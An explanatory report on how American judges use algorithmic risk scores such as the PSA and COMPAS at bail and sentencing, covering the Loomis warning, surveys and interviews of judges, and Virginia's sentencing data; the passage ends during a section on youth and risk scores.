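# How judges use algorithmic risk scores, and whether written warnings change what they do

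## Risk scores in court and the warning Wisconsin requires

In American criminal courts, a risk score is a number or label that ranks a defendant by the estimated likelihood of some future event, usually a new arrest or a missed court date. Court or corrections staff produce it with a risk tool, usually a weighted checklist of facts such as age and criminal history. A judge may see a score when deciding whether to release someone before trial and again when choosing a sentence after a conviction, but the judge still makes the decision in both cases.

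A tool can predict well and still make no difference in court. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on prediction tools and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) distinguish three questions: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge does, and what judges do with its output. Wisconsin has tried to influence what judges do by requiring a written warning. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the state's Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS only if it comes with a warning about its limits. How much such a warning could achieve depends on how much weight judges already give the scores.

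### From checklist to recommendation

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that many jurisdictions use at bail, has a public scoring formula. *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico* reports that the philanthropy Arnold Ventures built the tool from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions. The weights came from a logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates how strongly each fact about a person is associated with a later outcome when the other facts stay the same. The method expresses each association as an odds ratio. A ratio of 2 for a pending charge would mean that a pending charge doubles the odds of a new arrest. Stanford Law School (2019) reports that the designers then rounded the ratios to make scoring easier and to help the tool work in new places.

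Staff look up nine facts and work out three results: one for missed court dates, one for any new arrest and one for a new violent arrest. Take an invented defendant, aged 22, whom police arrest for shoplifting while an earlier charge is still pending. He has one misdemeanour conviction and missed one hearing last year. With the points in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide from an initiative that helps jurisdictions adopt the tool, his new-arrest total comes out like this:

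| Fact | Points available | Invented defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 2 if 22 or younger | 2 |
| Pending charge at time of arrest | 3 | 3 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 |
| Prior felony conviction | 1 | 0 |
| Prior violent convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more | 0 |
| Missed court dates, past two years | 1 for one, 2 for two or more | 1 |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | 2 | 0 |
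| Total | 13 | 7 |

A second table converts the total to a scale from 1 to 6, where his 7 points become a score of 5. If he had been arrested after his 23rd birthday and nothing else were different, he would have had 5 points and a score of 4. The tool weights the same facts differently for the other outcomes. He scores 4 out of 6 for missing court. He gets 2 points for violence, and the judge sees no "violence flag" because the tool raises one only at 4 points or more.

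Most tools in use are about this simple. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one real-world case of advanced machine learning in the field, at Pennsylvania's parole board. The company behind COMPAS keeps the tool's weights secret, but researchers who have tried to reconstruct them think COMPAS is also close to a weighted sum.

COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10 and place a defendant within a comparison group. A 9 means the defendant is in the second-highest tenth of that group, not that they have a 90 percent chance of reoffending. Scores of 1 to 4 are labeled "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high".

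Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* explains that a PSA score is not itself a recommendation. A local team that usually includes judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and police decides how scores translate into recommendations. The team draws up a grid with the missed-court score along one side and the new-arrest score along the other. Each box holds a level of release, and each level has its own conditions, which may be only court-date reminders or may include regular check-ins and electronic monitoring. The invented defendant, with scores of 4 and 5, could face monthly check-ins in one county and a curfew in the next.

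Teams can also add exceptions. Someone with no record who is charged with a first-degree violent offence will score very low, but many teams advise judges to consider stricter conditions in such a case whatever the score. A judge who departs from the grid is therefore departing from county policy, and may still think the prediction is sound.

### The policy choice inside a cut-off

Lowering the cut-off score for jail means jailing more people who would not have reoffended, while raising it means releasing more people who go on to offend. In *Code is law*, Engel, Linhardt and Schubert (2025) measured this trade-off for COMPAS. They used records from Broward County, Florida, obtained by the news organisation ProPublica, which show each defendant's score and whether a new charge followed within two years. In the 1,440 cases they set aside for testing, 514 people reoffended and 926 did not. They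 then worked out what would have happened if a judge had jailed everyone at or above a given score and released everyone else.

With a cut-off of 4, the judge would have jailed 577 people who did not reoffend and released 73 who did. With a cut-off of 7, the judge would have jailed 239 people who did not reoffend and released 275 who did. Raising the cut-off from 4 to 7 therefore spares 338 people a needless stay in jail but releases 202 more who reoffend. Anyone who prefers the lower cut-off is accepting about five needless jailings to prevent three wrongful releases. Reoffending data can't show whether that trade-off is fair.

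Choosing the cut-off with the fewest errors still assumes that the two kinds of error matter equally, as Engel and colleagues point out. They found the fewest errors at a cut-off of 9, while a cut-off of 7 produces 514, exactly as many as releasing everybody would. They also trained a model to correct the COMPAS predictions for overall accuracy. On average, its predictions would have meant releasing 761 of the 926 people who stayed out of trouble and jailing only 201 of the 514 who did not, which a legislature could reasonably find too lenient.

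The exercise is artificial, since judges don't jail by score alone. The cut-off of 4 is also harsher than Engel and colleagues' term "medium risk" suggests, because the COMPAS bands class a 4 as low. The two-year follow-up probably also counts some new offences committed after a case would have ended, which a bail judge has no power to prevent by detention. Their broader charge, that COMPAS is biased against defendants as a group, also seems to merit some caution. The user manual leaves the choice of cut-off to the user, and their own simulations show that the imbalance depends heavily on how many low-risk people the police bring in. Their narrower complaint, that a score or label doesn't show a judge how many mistaken jailings would result from acting on it, is more convincing. They want legislatures or courts to decide openly how many such mistakes to accept.

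### Where judges see scores, and who may ignore them

Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use the PSA statewide in bail decisions. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Implementing the PSA* also lists more than 140 counties and cities elsewhere, including Los Angeles County and 13 counties in Wisconsin. Three of the listed counties adopted it in 2026. *National Landscape*, a web survey of more than 1,000 counties, found pretrial tools of some kind in at least one county in almost every state.

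The best list of where risk assessment is used at sentencing is in the online appendix to an economics paper, Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024). It includes 27 states that use some form of risk assessment and six more where at least one county uses or permits it. Their practices differ considerably. Colorado's entry concerns only sex offenders, and New York encourages the use of scores without requiring it. Scores are also used where no judge is involved. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Risk Assessment Landscape*, a US Justice Department overview, includes tools for planning programmes in jail and prison and for setting supervision levels on probation and parole.

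Some states require judges to consider risk scores, as Kentucky law does at sentencing. Judges may still reject a score. *How the PSA Works*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, likewise states that the tool does not replace judicial discretion. Wisconsin's appeals court held similarly in 2015 that a sentencing court may use parts of a COMPAS assessment and reject others.

### What the Loomis ruling allows

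Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee an officer and operating a vehicle without the owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a background report on Loomis, called a presentence report, with a COMPAS assessment attached. The assessment rated him high on all three of its risk scales, which covered pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The judge cited it among the reasons for ruling out probation and sentenced Loomis to six years of confinement and five years of supervision.

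Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process because he could not test a secret formula for accuracy, the score described a group and not him, and the tool took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments and upheld the sentence. The justices reasoned that Loomis could check the answers about his own record that went into the score, and that a judge who treats the score as only one factor among several can still give an individual sentence. They also concluded that including sex makes the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex when sentencing him.

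But the court limited the use of COMPAS. A sentencing judge may use the score to help divert low-risk offenders from prison. The judge may also use it to help assess whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, and to help set the terms of probation or supervision, including the response to violations. The judge may not use it to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. It also may not be the deciding factor in whether community supervision would work.

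These rules are in tension. For a borderline defendant, whether the person can be supervised safely is nearly the same question as whether the person goes to prison, yet the score may inform the judge's answer to the first and may not determine the answer to the second. In practice, the rules work together because the judge must explain the factors, apart from COMPAS, that independently support the sentence. This explanation puts the judge's reasoning on paper, but it cannot show whether the judge would have chosen the same sentence without seeing the score.

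Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately to insist that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it, by which she meant depend on it. Researchers who study decisions use "rely" more broadly, to cover any change in a decision caused by seeing the score. In that sense, a Wisconsin judge who lawfully considers a score and changes a decision slightly because of it has relied on it. Justice Abrahamson would have gone further than the majority and required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also admitted that the justices had struggled to understand COMPAS. They had asked the lawyers on both sides how it worked and got few answers.

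### What the warning contains

Any presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must carry a written advisement. It has to list the limits on use just described, and the court added five cautions:

| What the judge should learn | What it bears on |
|---|---|
| The maker treats COMPAS as proprietary and has not disclosed how it weighs the factors or calculates the scores | Individual accuracy |
| Scores come from group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk person | Individual accuracy |
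| The comparison sample is national, nobody has yet validated the tool on a Wisconsin population, and tools need constant monitoring and re-norming as populations change | Individual accuracy |
| Some studies have raised the question of whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as higher risk | Race |
| The tool's intended users were corrections staff deciding on treatment, supervision and parole, and its developers did not design it for sentencing | Purpose |

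The cautions about accuracy differ in what anyone could do about them. A local study would resolve the caution about Wisconsin, and the court said the wording should change if such a study appeared. The table gives the text as of 2016. The caution about group data applies to every statistical prediction, however good. Because the calculation is secret, the judge cannot check it. This is a reason to doubt the score, but not evidence that it is too high or too low.

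The caution about race raises the possibility that scores for minority offenders are too high, but gives no estimate of how much. A judge who took it seriously could lower those scores a little, a lot, or not at all and still follow the warning. The caution about purpose would apply even if the scores were perfectly accurate, because a sentence also serves aims such as deterrence and retribution, which COMPAS was never meant to address.

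The justices hoped the cautions would help judges assess a score's accuracy and give it suitable weight, and in particular keep them from giving it too much. A case comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, *State v. Loomis*, argued that such a warning was unlikely to work.

### Agreement, reliance and the possible effects of a warning

Court records show how often judges follow a recommendation, but not how much it influences them. In a hypothetical example, two bail judges each see 100 defendants for whom the county recommends release without money bail. Judge A releases 90 of them on those terms and Judge B releases 70. The agreement rate, meaning the share of cases in which decision and recommendation match, is 90 percent for A and 70 percent for B. A has 10 overrides, or departures from the recommendation, and B has 30. A's higher agreement rate does not establish that the recommendation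 influenced A more.

Suppose that, without seeing the score and recommendation, A would have released 88 people in the same cases and B only 45. Seeing the score and recommendation then changed A's total by 2 and B's by 25. B relies on the tool far more than A does, despite overriding it three times as often. A already tended to agree with the tool's designers and the county's policy team. Even these totals can hide the tool's influence, since a judge who switches five people to release and five others to bail shows no net change.

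Reliance is the difference between what a judge decides with the score and what the same judge would have decided without it. Researchers can't observe both decisions in one case, so they have to find or create comparable cases where the judge did not see a score. Agreement rates are much easier to collect, but they are weak evidence of reliance because a judge who agrees with the score might have made the same decision without it.

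A warning could act on any of four things:

- The judge's estimate of risk. A judge who reads "high" might put the chance of a new arrest at 60 percent, and at 50 percent after reading the cautions.
- The judge's confidence. The estimate might stay at 60 percent while the judge becomes less sure of it.
- The decision. Either change could lead to a different bail order or sentence, or to none, if the case was never close.
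- Accuracy, meaning how well the judge's estimates or decisions fit what defendants go on to do.

A warning can change judges' risk estimates without changing their decisions. A judge might lower every estimate by ten points and still release and detain the same people. A warning that makes judges rely less on a score improves accuracy only if they had been giving the score too much weight. If the score was better than their own hunches, the same warning makes their predictions worse.

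Accuracy is also the hardest of the four to measure. When a judge detains someone before trial, nobody learns whether that person would have come back to court. Sentencing adds another difficulty. A judge may impose a long sentence to punish a serious crime even when the offender is unlikely to reoffend, so a clean record afterwards would not mean the sentence was a mistake.

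## What judges say about risk scores

Most judges who have answered questions about risk scores say that a defendant's risk matters to their decisions. They disagree far more about whether a score helps them assess that risk. Some did not know how their own court's risk tool worked, or that their court had one.

### The Virginia survey

The fullest survey comes from Virginia. Since 2002, judges across the state have received a risk worksheet, the Nonviolent Risk Assessment, when they sentence people for certain drug and property felonies. Offenders who score below a cut-off are recommended for an alternative to state prison, such as probation, drug treatment, or a shorter stay in a local jail. The formula is public, and judges may disregard the result.

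Between November 2017 and January 2018, researchers posted an anonymous questionnaire to all 161 of Virginia's circuit court judges, who handle its felony cases. Eighty-five replied, or 53 percent, which is high for a survey of judges. Monahan, Metz and Garrett (2018), in *Judicial Appraisals of Risk Assessment in Sentencing*, reported that a strong majority thought these sentences should take risk into account. Garrett and Monahan (2020), in *Judging Risk*, give more of the answers:

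| What the judges said | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| The sentence should reflect the risk of a new crime as well as the seriousness of this one | About 80% |
| "Familiar" or "very familiar" with the tool | About 80% |
| "Always" or "almost always" consider its result | About half |
| "Usually" consider its result | About a third |
| Rely equally on the tool and their own experience | About half |
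| Rely mainly on their own experience | About a third |
| Local alternatives, such as drug programmes, are "less than adequate" | 70% |
| Local alternatives are "virtually non-existent" | 5% |

About five in six judges say they consider the score at least usually, and the rest do so less often or never. About one in five did not call themselves familiar with the tool, though it had been on their paperwork for 15 years, and Garrett and Monahan found that judges had received almost no training in it. *Risk and Resources* (Metz, Monahan and colleagues, 2019) also describes judges who did not know the tool's purpose or the research behind it. Others were hostile, including one who paid the worksheets very little attention and added, "I also don't go to psychics."

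A judge could consider every risk score and still reject most of the recommendations. In the 2016 fiscal year, only 42 percent of the offenders who scored as low risk received an alternative sentence. Because the survey was anonymous, the researchers couldn't compare a judge's answers with that judge's sentencing decisions.

The judges' main explanation was that they had nowhere to send people. One wrote that the local mental health service took thirteen weeks to offer a first interview. Three-quarters of respondents said more programmes would change their sentencing. *Assessing Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2019) checked this against data on treatment services and found that the likelihood of an alternative sentence without jail was 44 percent in the areas with the fewest services and 71 percent in those with the most.

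This supports the judges' account, though perhaps only in part. No judicial circuit gave alternatives of any kind to more than 67 percent of its low-risk offenders, so the 71 percent is probably a share of those who got an alternative, not of everyone who qualified. If so, the availability of treatment places helps explain why some judges choose a programme over a local jail, but it explains less about why so many low-risk offenders still go to state prison.

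The researchers also asked judges about a possible remedy: requiring written reasons whenever they refused a low-risk offender an alternative sentence. Six in ten expected this to increase alternative sentences, but two-thirds opposed it, and several complained about the extra paperwork. Wisconsin's duty to explain instead limits reliance on the score, since judges there must give reasons independent of it.

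An earlier survey by Steven Chanenson and Jordan Hyatt, which Garrett and Monahan summarise, reached 137 judges in 37 states. Many believed their own judgement was more accurate than a risk tool. They were also more willing to use scores to release low-risk people than to imprison high-risk ones. Chanenson and Hyatt warned that the sample was small and unrepresentative, so the survey can't show how common these views are.

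### Courts where judges ignore the tool

Some courts adopt a risk tool but work much as they did before. Sociologists call this gap between an organisation's official practice and its daily work decoupling. *Algorithms in practice* (Christin, 2017) compares the use of algorithms in newsrooms and criminal courts. Christin studied three courts in the United States and one in France, and interviewed judges, defence lawyers and probation officers, among others. Many judges and prosecutors did not use the scores, according to Stanford News' *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017). Many court staff doubted tools from for-profit companies, and a former prosecutor objected that the output was only as good as the controversial data put into it.

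Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, summarises Christin's findings from one court in the South. Judges there effectively ignored risk scores, which they thought were a way to police their discretion and devalue their skills.

In July 2020 Pennsylvania introduced a sentencing tool that adds up points for facts such as age, sex and prior convictions. Judges don't see the total, because the state's Sentencing Commission had removed it from their form after years of public criticism and left only a short label. The form reads "Additional Information" if the defendant is low or high risk, and "NA" if the defendant is in between. "Additional Information" is a suggestion that the judge order a presentence report, and it doesn't show whether the defendant is low or high risk.

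For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 judges in five Pennsylvania counties, along with probation officers and commission staff. Only two of the judges regularly consulted the risk assessment tool, and neither could recall it ever affecting a decision to order a report. Five of the 15 called it "useless" or "worthless".

The judges had settled habits about when to order a presentence report, and none wanted to change them. Nearly half found the reports unhelpful, often because they could get the same facts by talking to the defendant. Getting a report can also take 60 days or more, and the defendant may spend that time in jail.

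Many judges also knew very little about the tool. All but two had some misconception about it, and several asked Pruss to show them where on the form the label appeared. One phoned a supervising judge during the interview because they did not believe their county had such a tool. The commission had planned six months of training, but the pandemic disrupted it. One interviewee was attending an online course for judges while talking to Pruss, which suggests that the training might not have helped much anyway.

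About half the judges worried that a formula would hide the defendant's humanity. Some suspected racial bias, and others thought that experienced judges did not need the help. Pruss treats these objections as secondary. Doubts about the tool's predictions tended to come up only when she asked about other concerns, and most of the judges wanted more data at sentencing. Only one of the four judges who strongly supported risk tools in general regularly looked at this tool.

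Pruss approached 86 judges and only 15 agreed to talk, which is a small sample. But those 15 were probably more interested in risk tools than their colleagues, and some of the judges who refused said they knew too little about the tool, so the true level of use may be even lower. The commission's analysis also found no change in how often judges ordered reports. It is less clear how far the finding applies elsewhere. Pennsylvania's judges ignored a vague label about a report they didn't want, which is weak evidence about how a judge would respond to a COMPAS score of 9.

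The interviews suggest two problems with a written warning like Wisconsin's. A judge who never finds the score on the form is unlikely to read the cautions attached to it. And some judges already have the doubts the warning is meant to raise, so they may learn little from it.

### Selective use at bail

Bail judges seem to make more use of scores, perhaps because they have so little other information. *What Do Criminal Justice Professionals Think About Risk Assessment at Pretrial?* (DeMichele and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of judges, prosecutors, defenders and pretrial staff in 30 jurisdictions. Of the judges, 63 percent said they always or often agreed with the scores, and 79 percent said their decisions were always or often consistent with the recommendations. If the same judges answered both questions, at least 16 percent regularly decided in line with the recommendations without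 regularly agreeing with the scores. Like agreement rates from court records, these answers don't show how much the tool influenced anyone.

Between July 2022 and July 2023, Esthappan studied how judges use scores from case to case by interviewing 27 judges in four large urban courts and observing 50 hours of hearings in one of them. The interviewees made up 44 percent of the judges who handled bail hearings in the four courts. Each court used a different tool.

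Most of the judges knew that the scores contained errors, but found them useful when time was short. One said the score mattered most when he had not read the file and the defendant was already in front of him. Another found only very high or very low scores helpful, since she learned nothing from a middling score that she wouldn't have guessed.

The judges set scores aside when the scores clashed with their own view of the case. One judge described rejecting a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing 0.1 grams of crack, because the score reflected a long criminal history. Months later, Esthappan watched the same judge cut off a defence lawyer who was citing a client's low score. The charge involved a gun with an extended magazine, and the judge ordered detention. In both cases she relied on her own view of the charge rather than the score.

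Judges also used scores to shield themselves from criticism. They feared releasing someone who then hurt a person and made the news, but nobody held them to account for detaining someone who would have caused no trouble. One admitted that judges sometimes cite a score "as a justification to do something that a victim doesn't want". In the hearings Esthappan observed, judges often began by saying that a validated risk assessment guided their decisions. When a score was inconvenient, they would say "despite" the score and then give their own assessment.

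Esthappan concludes that judges invoked scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. The evidence for selective use is good, but describing the decisions as punitive seems too narrow. The judge who cited scores against a victim's wishes was talking about victims who wanted the defendant locked up, so in those cases the score helped justify release.

DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues (2021), in *The Intuitive-Override Model*, interviewed judges in three places that use the PSA and found similar unease. The judges struggled to reconcile a statistical score with what they were trying to learn about a defendant's life. They also used criminal records and past violence to assess how blameworthy a defendant was, which is different from how likely the defendant was to miss a court date. They held mixed views on whether risk tools are biased against people of colour.

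Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in pretrial systems across eight jurisdictions and found that the officers who administer the tools, like judges, can override recommendations. Esthappan cites other research describing court officers who adjust the inputs until the score fits their own opinion. A judge who agrees with such a score may be agreeing with the officer's opinion. Robson (2024), in *Risk Roulette*, says that studies of judges' attitudes tend to overlook the laws and procedures that limit how a judge can act on a score.

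### Stated trust and actual use

People's opinions of algorithms can be a poor guide to how they use them. *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms* (Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this, run in late 2022 with 1,019 people who had worked in law or law enforcement. Each participant read short profiles of real defendants from Broward County and estimated the chance that each would commit another felony within two years. They then saw a second estimate and could revise their own. The researchers randomly attributed the second estimate to an algorithm, an experienced judge or a survey of 286 people, but kept the number the same.

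They measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

Someone who starts at 40 percent, sees advice of 60 percent and moves to 45 percent has moved 5 of the 20 points toward the advice, which is a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely.

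Whatever the source of the advice, 79 percent of people gave it less weight than their own estimates. Participants gave the algorithm about 6 percent more weight than the judge, and the judge about 12 percent more than the survey. The difference between the algorithm and the judge is small. When the researchers measured only how close the final estimates came to the advice, it was about one point and could have been chance. In a separate experiment on sentence lengths, participants gave an algorithm and a judge about equal weight, and gave the most weight to prosecutors and experienced probation officers.

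The participants' explanations often didn't match their behaviour. One wrote that algorithms "aren't super reliable for human behaviors" after changing every estimate to match the algorithm's. Another wrote that algorithms are good but had given this one no weight.

Only 2.8 percent of the participants, or about 29 people, had experience as judges. Kennedy and colleagues considered this too few to analyse separately, so their results mostly describe lawyers, paralegals and police. The participants' predictions also didn't affect anyone's liberty. The study is good evidence that legal professionals can misdescribe their own use of an algorithm, but it doesn't show how often judges do so.

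Another recent survey has the same gap. In *Multi-study examination of criminal-legal professionals' use of risk assessments in pretrial decision-making*, Knes, Lowder and colleagues (2025) questioned 146 professionals across the United States about bail, but only about 12 of them (8.3 percent) were judges. The Virginia survey is older but still much better evidence of what judges think.

### What judges cannot report

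Judges can report what they know about a tool and why they object to it. Researchers could not have learned from court records alone that Pennsylvania judges couldn't find the label on the form. Judges are much less able to report how a score affected them, because they can't observe what they would have decided without it.

Suppose a judge is leaning towards 12 months in jail, sees a high score and settles on 15. When asked why, the judge cites the offender's age and four earlier convictions. The judge may be sincere, but those facts also went into the score, so the judge can't easily tell whether the extra three months came from those facts or from the "high" label.

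About a third of Virginia judges said they relied mainly on their own experience, yet Stevenson and Doleac found that the state's risk scores changed sentences. Both findings can be true, because other judges may have accounted for the change. But a judge's claim to be independent isn't enough to show that the scores had no effect on that judge's sentences.

Judges may also describe themselves too favorably. Nine of the 15 whom Pruss interviewed said without prompting that judges don't like being told what to do, but none of the nine thought this applied to them. Seven said that their own sentencing was better than other judges'. Wisconsin judges have another reason to play down a score's influence, because the *Loomis* ruling does not let them use it to decide whether someone goes to prison.

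## How Virginia judges used a risk score at sentencing

Researchers can sometimes use court records to detect influences on judges that the judges can't report themselves. Virginia's records are well suited to this because the state introduced its sentencing tools on known dates, tied recommendations to fixed cut-off scores, and has kept a database of felony sentences since 1995. The economists Stevenson and Doleac used these records to estimate how much the tools changed sentences. They released a working paper in 2019, and a journal published a revised version in 2024. The main results are similar in both versions, but some figures changed, and the most worrying finding about race comes from the working paper.

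### The checkbox for nonviolent offenders

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole, required offenders to serve at least 85 percent of their sentences, and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, lawmakers wanted to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison. They directed a new Sentencing Commission to find the ones least likely to reoffend. The Commission tested a risk tool in six judicial circuits and launched a revised version statewide in July 2002.

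The tool covers drug, larceny and fraud felonies. Offenders qualify only if the sentencing guidelines recommend jail or prison. They are ineligible if they have a current or past violent conviction, sold a large quantity of cocaine, or face a mandatory minimum sentence.

To build the tool, the Commission took a random sample of 1,500 nonviolent offenders and looked for facts that predicted a new felony conviction within three years of their return to the community. The checklist covered the type of offence, any additional offences, sex, age, employment, marital status, recent arrests or confinement, earlier felony convictions and earlier adult incarcerations. Being under 30 added 13 points and five or more earlier incarcerations added 9, so a 25-year-old who had never been incarcerated could score higher than a 50-year-old who had been incarcerated five times.

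A probation officer or prosecutor fills in the worksheets after conviction, and the judge receives them before sentencing. The cover sheet shows the sentence range that the guidelines recommend. A checkbox just below the range is labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", and staff tick it if the score is below the cut-off. The score is on a later page and comes with no estimate of the chance of reoffending, so most judges were probably responding to the yes-or-no recommendation rather than the score.

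A shorter stay in a local jail counts as an alternative only for someone facing prison, which in Virginia means more than 12 months. For someone facing jail, the alternative is probation or another penalty without custody. Judges must give written reasons for a sentence outside the guidelines. After a tick, both the alternative and the original range count as within the guidelines, so a judge can accept or ignore the tick without explaining why.

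The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) puts agreement with the guidelines at 88 percent among nonviolent offenders eligible for a risk score in the year to June 2025. That figure includes cases where the judge ignored a tick for an alternative and chose an ordinary sentence, so it doesn't measure how often judges followed the risk score. Of the 4,225 offenders with a completed form, 49 percent got a tick, and judges gave some form of alternative to 49.3 percent of those, or about a thousand people. Roughly a third of the alternatives involved jail in place of prison.

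After a review that ended in 2012, the Commission replaced the tool that Stevenson and Doleac studied with two new ones, one for drug offences and one for larceny and fraud, and stopped counting employment and marital status. The current tools recommend alternatives for about half of the people they cover, nearly twice the share that lawmakers had in mind in 1994.

Individual judges varied widely around the statewide average. In the 2016 fiscal year, according to *Assessing Risk*, one judge gave alternatives to 7 percent of low-risk offenders and another to 85 percent. Judges also gave alternatives to 941 people whose scores were too high to be classed as low-risk, or 23 percent of that group.

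### A separate tool for sex offences

Virginia launched its tool for sex offences a year earlier, in July 2001. The Commission built it from the records of 579 offenders to predict whether an offender would be arrested again within five years for a sex offence or another crime against a person. It uses facts such as age, education, employment, the offender's relationship with the victim and earlier arrests.

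This tool can raise the top of the guideline range but never lower it. A score of 28 to 33 raises the top by 50 percent, a score of 34 to 43 by 100 percent, and a score of 44 or more by 300 percent. If the top of the range for an offence was 10 years, it would become 15, 20 or 40 years. The guidelines also recommend prison for everyone who scores 28 or more. A score below 28 doesn't change the range, and the judge sees three empty boxes on the cover sheet.

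Judges now rarely impose the longer sentences that a high risk score allows. In the year to June 2025, the tool applied to 253 of the 268 people sentenced under the sexual assault guidelines. It raised the upper limit of the guideline range for 72 of them, and judges chose a sentence within the added range for eight. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission counted no such sentences among the 61 people whose upper limit was raised under the rape guidelines.

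### What happened at the cut-off

Someone who scores just below the cut-off for nonviolent offenders gets a tick, and someone who scores just above it doesn't. The two should pose almost the same risk. If sentences jump at exactly that point, the tick is the likely cause. This is the idea behind regression discontinuity. Researchers fit one line to the sentences of people below the cut-off and another to those of people above it, then measure the gap where the lines meet the cut-off. In simplified form:

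sentence = a + b × score + c × (1 if above the cut-off, 0 if below) + other known facts

The number b describes how sentences rise gradually with the score, and c is the jump.

The comparison fails if staff adjust the points to get favoured defendants below the cut-off. People just below it would then differ from people just above it in ways that affect their sentences. Stevenson and Doleac checked for this and found no jump at the cut-off in age, race, sex, offence, recent convictions or recommended sentence. They could learn less from the distribution of scores, which is uneven because many items add points in multiples of three.

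In the working paper, defendants just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023), prepared for the published article, repeats the result for sentence length with 9,404 cases and finds a difference of 1.75 months on an average sentence of 10.7 months. The tick had an effect, but it is hard to say how large, because the margin of error runs from almost nothing to a little over three months.

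The jump at the cut-off is 6 points, far smaller than the overall gap between the two groups. In the working paper, 44 percent of defendants with a tick got an alternative, against 16 percent of those without one, a gap of 28 points. The 6-point and 28-point figures aren't strictly comparable, since a jail term can count as an alternative to prison. Even so, much of the 28-point gap probably comes from people whom judges would have treated leniently anyway.

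Comparing defendants just above and below a cut-off shows the tool's effect only in borderline cases. To study a wider range of defendants, Stevenson and Doleac needed scores for people sentenced before the tool existed, so they predicted them from age, offence and criminal history. According to the working paper, after Virginia introduced the tool, sentences rose by about 10 percent for the fifth of defendants with the highest predicted scores and fell by about 7 percent for the fifth with the lowest. In a related test in the appendix, the link between predicted risk and sentence length grew stronger by about a quarter.

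### Why incarceration did not fall

Stevenson and Doleac estimated the tool's overall effect using difference-in-differences. Suppose that incarceration falls from 80 to 77 percent among defendants eligible for a new tool, and from 70 to 68 percent among ineligible defendants over the same period. The rate for eligible defendants fell by 3 points, but 2 of those points would probably have happened anyway, so the estimated effect of the tool is a fall of 1 point. This method works only if the two groups' rates would have changed by the same amount without the tool. In Virginia, the two rates had moved similarly before 2002, which makes that assumption more plausible.

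The appendix compares about 65,000 felony cases from the two years before and the two years after the nonviolent tool arrived. The ranges in this table follow from its standard errors:

| Outcome | Estimated effect of the tool | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | up 1.0 point | down 0.7 to up 2.7 points |
| Sentence length | up 4 percent | no change to up 9 percent |
| New felony conviction within three years | up 0.8 point | down 0.2 to up 1.8 points |

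None of these estimates is clearly different from zero, but they make a large benefit very unlikely. The working paper reported a small but statistically significant rise of about one point in new convictions. In the main version in the appendix, the rise is no longer significant, though it is significant when the comparison covers six or eight years of cases. No version shows a clear fall in new convictions.

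The tick for low-risk defendants was meant to keep people out of custody. It changed sentences but did not reduce custody overall, apparently because judges also reacted when the box was empty. The guidelines recommended the same sentence as before for defendants without a tick, but a judge could easily read the empty box as a sign that the defendant was not low risk. If judges then jailed more of these defendants, that would offset the drop in custody among those with a tick.

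Judges also seem to have lost interest in the tool. In the working paper, the jump at the cut-off was largest in the first two years. It had shrunk a year later, and in most later periods it was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of low-risk defendants who got an alternative fell from 45–50 percent in the early years to 35–40 percent by 2017. The effects of training and novelty may have worn off, or judges may have tried the tool and learned little from it. The main results come from the period when judges gave the tool the most attention.

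The latest agreement rate, 49.3 percent, is back at the early level. Judges may be more willing to follow the new tools, but an agreement rate can't establish that. The mix of cases may also have changed, since judges sentenced 7,416 people with completed forms in fiscal year 2016 and only 4,225 in fiscal year 2025. Finding out whether reliance has recovered would require repeating the cut-off comparison on recent cases.

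### Youth as a risk and as a reason for mercy

Young people reoffend more often than older people, which raises their risk scores. Courts have also long treated them as less to blame for their crimes, because they are more impulsive and more easily led, and many will grow out of breaking the law. Slobogin and Stevenson (2018), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, point out that youth can therefore be a reason for a longer sentence or a shorter one. A judge can weigh these two arguments openly, but may never do so when age is hidden in a score.

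The problem could be serious with some tools. Age accounts for roughly 60 percent of the COMPAS score for violent reoffending, according to a San Quentin News report on the same research, *risk assessment tools designed against youth offenders*. A judge who took a high score as evidence of bad character would be holding the defendant's youth against them without realising it. The Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018) quotes the researchers' fear that judges might use youth as a "blame-aggravator". A law review article, *Young and Dangerous*, argues that this would contradict centuries of legal doctrine on punishing the young.

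Virginia's records show how judges handled this conflict. Stevenson and Doleac found that defendants aged 23 or older were 15 percentage points more likely to have a low-risk score than younger defendants with the same guideline recommendation. If judges had followed the tool, defendants under 23 would have done much worse than older ones.

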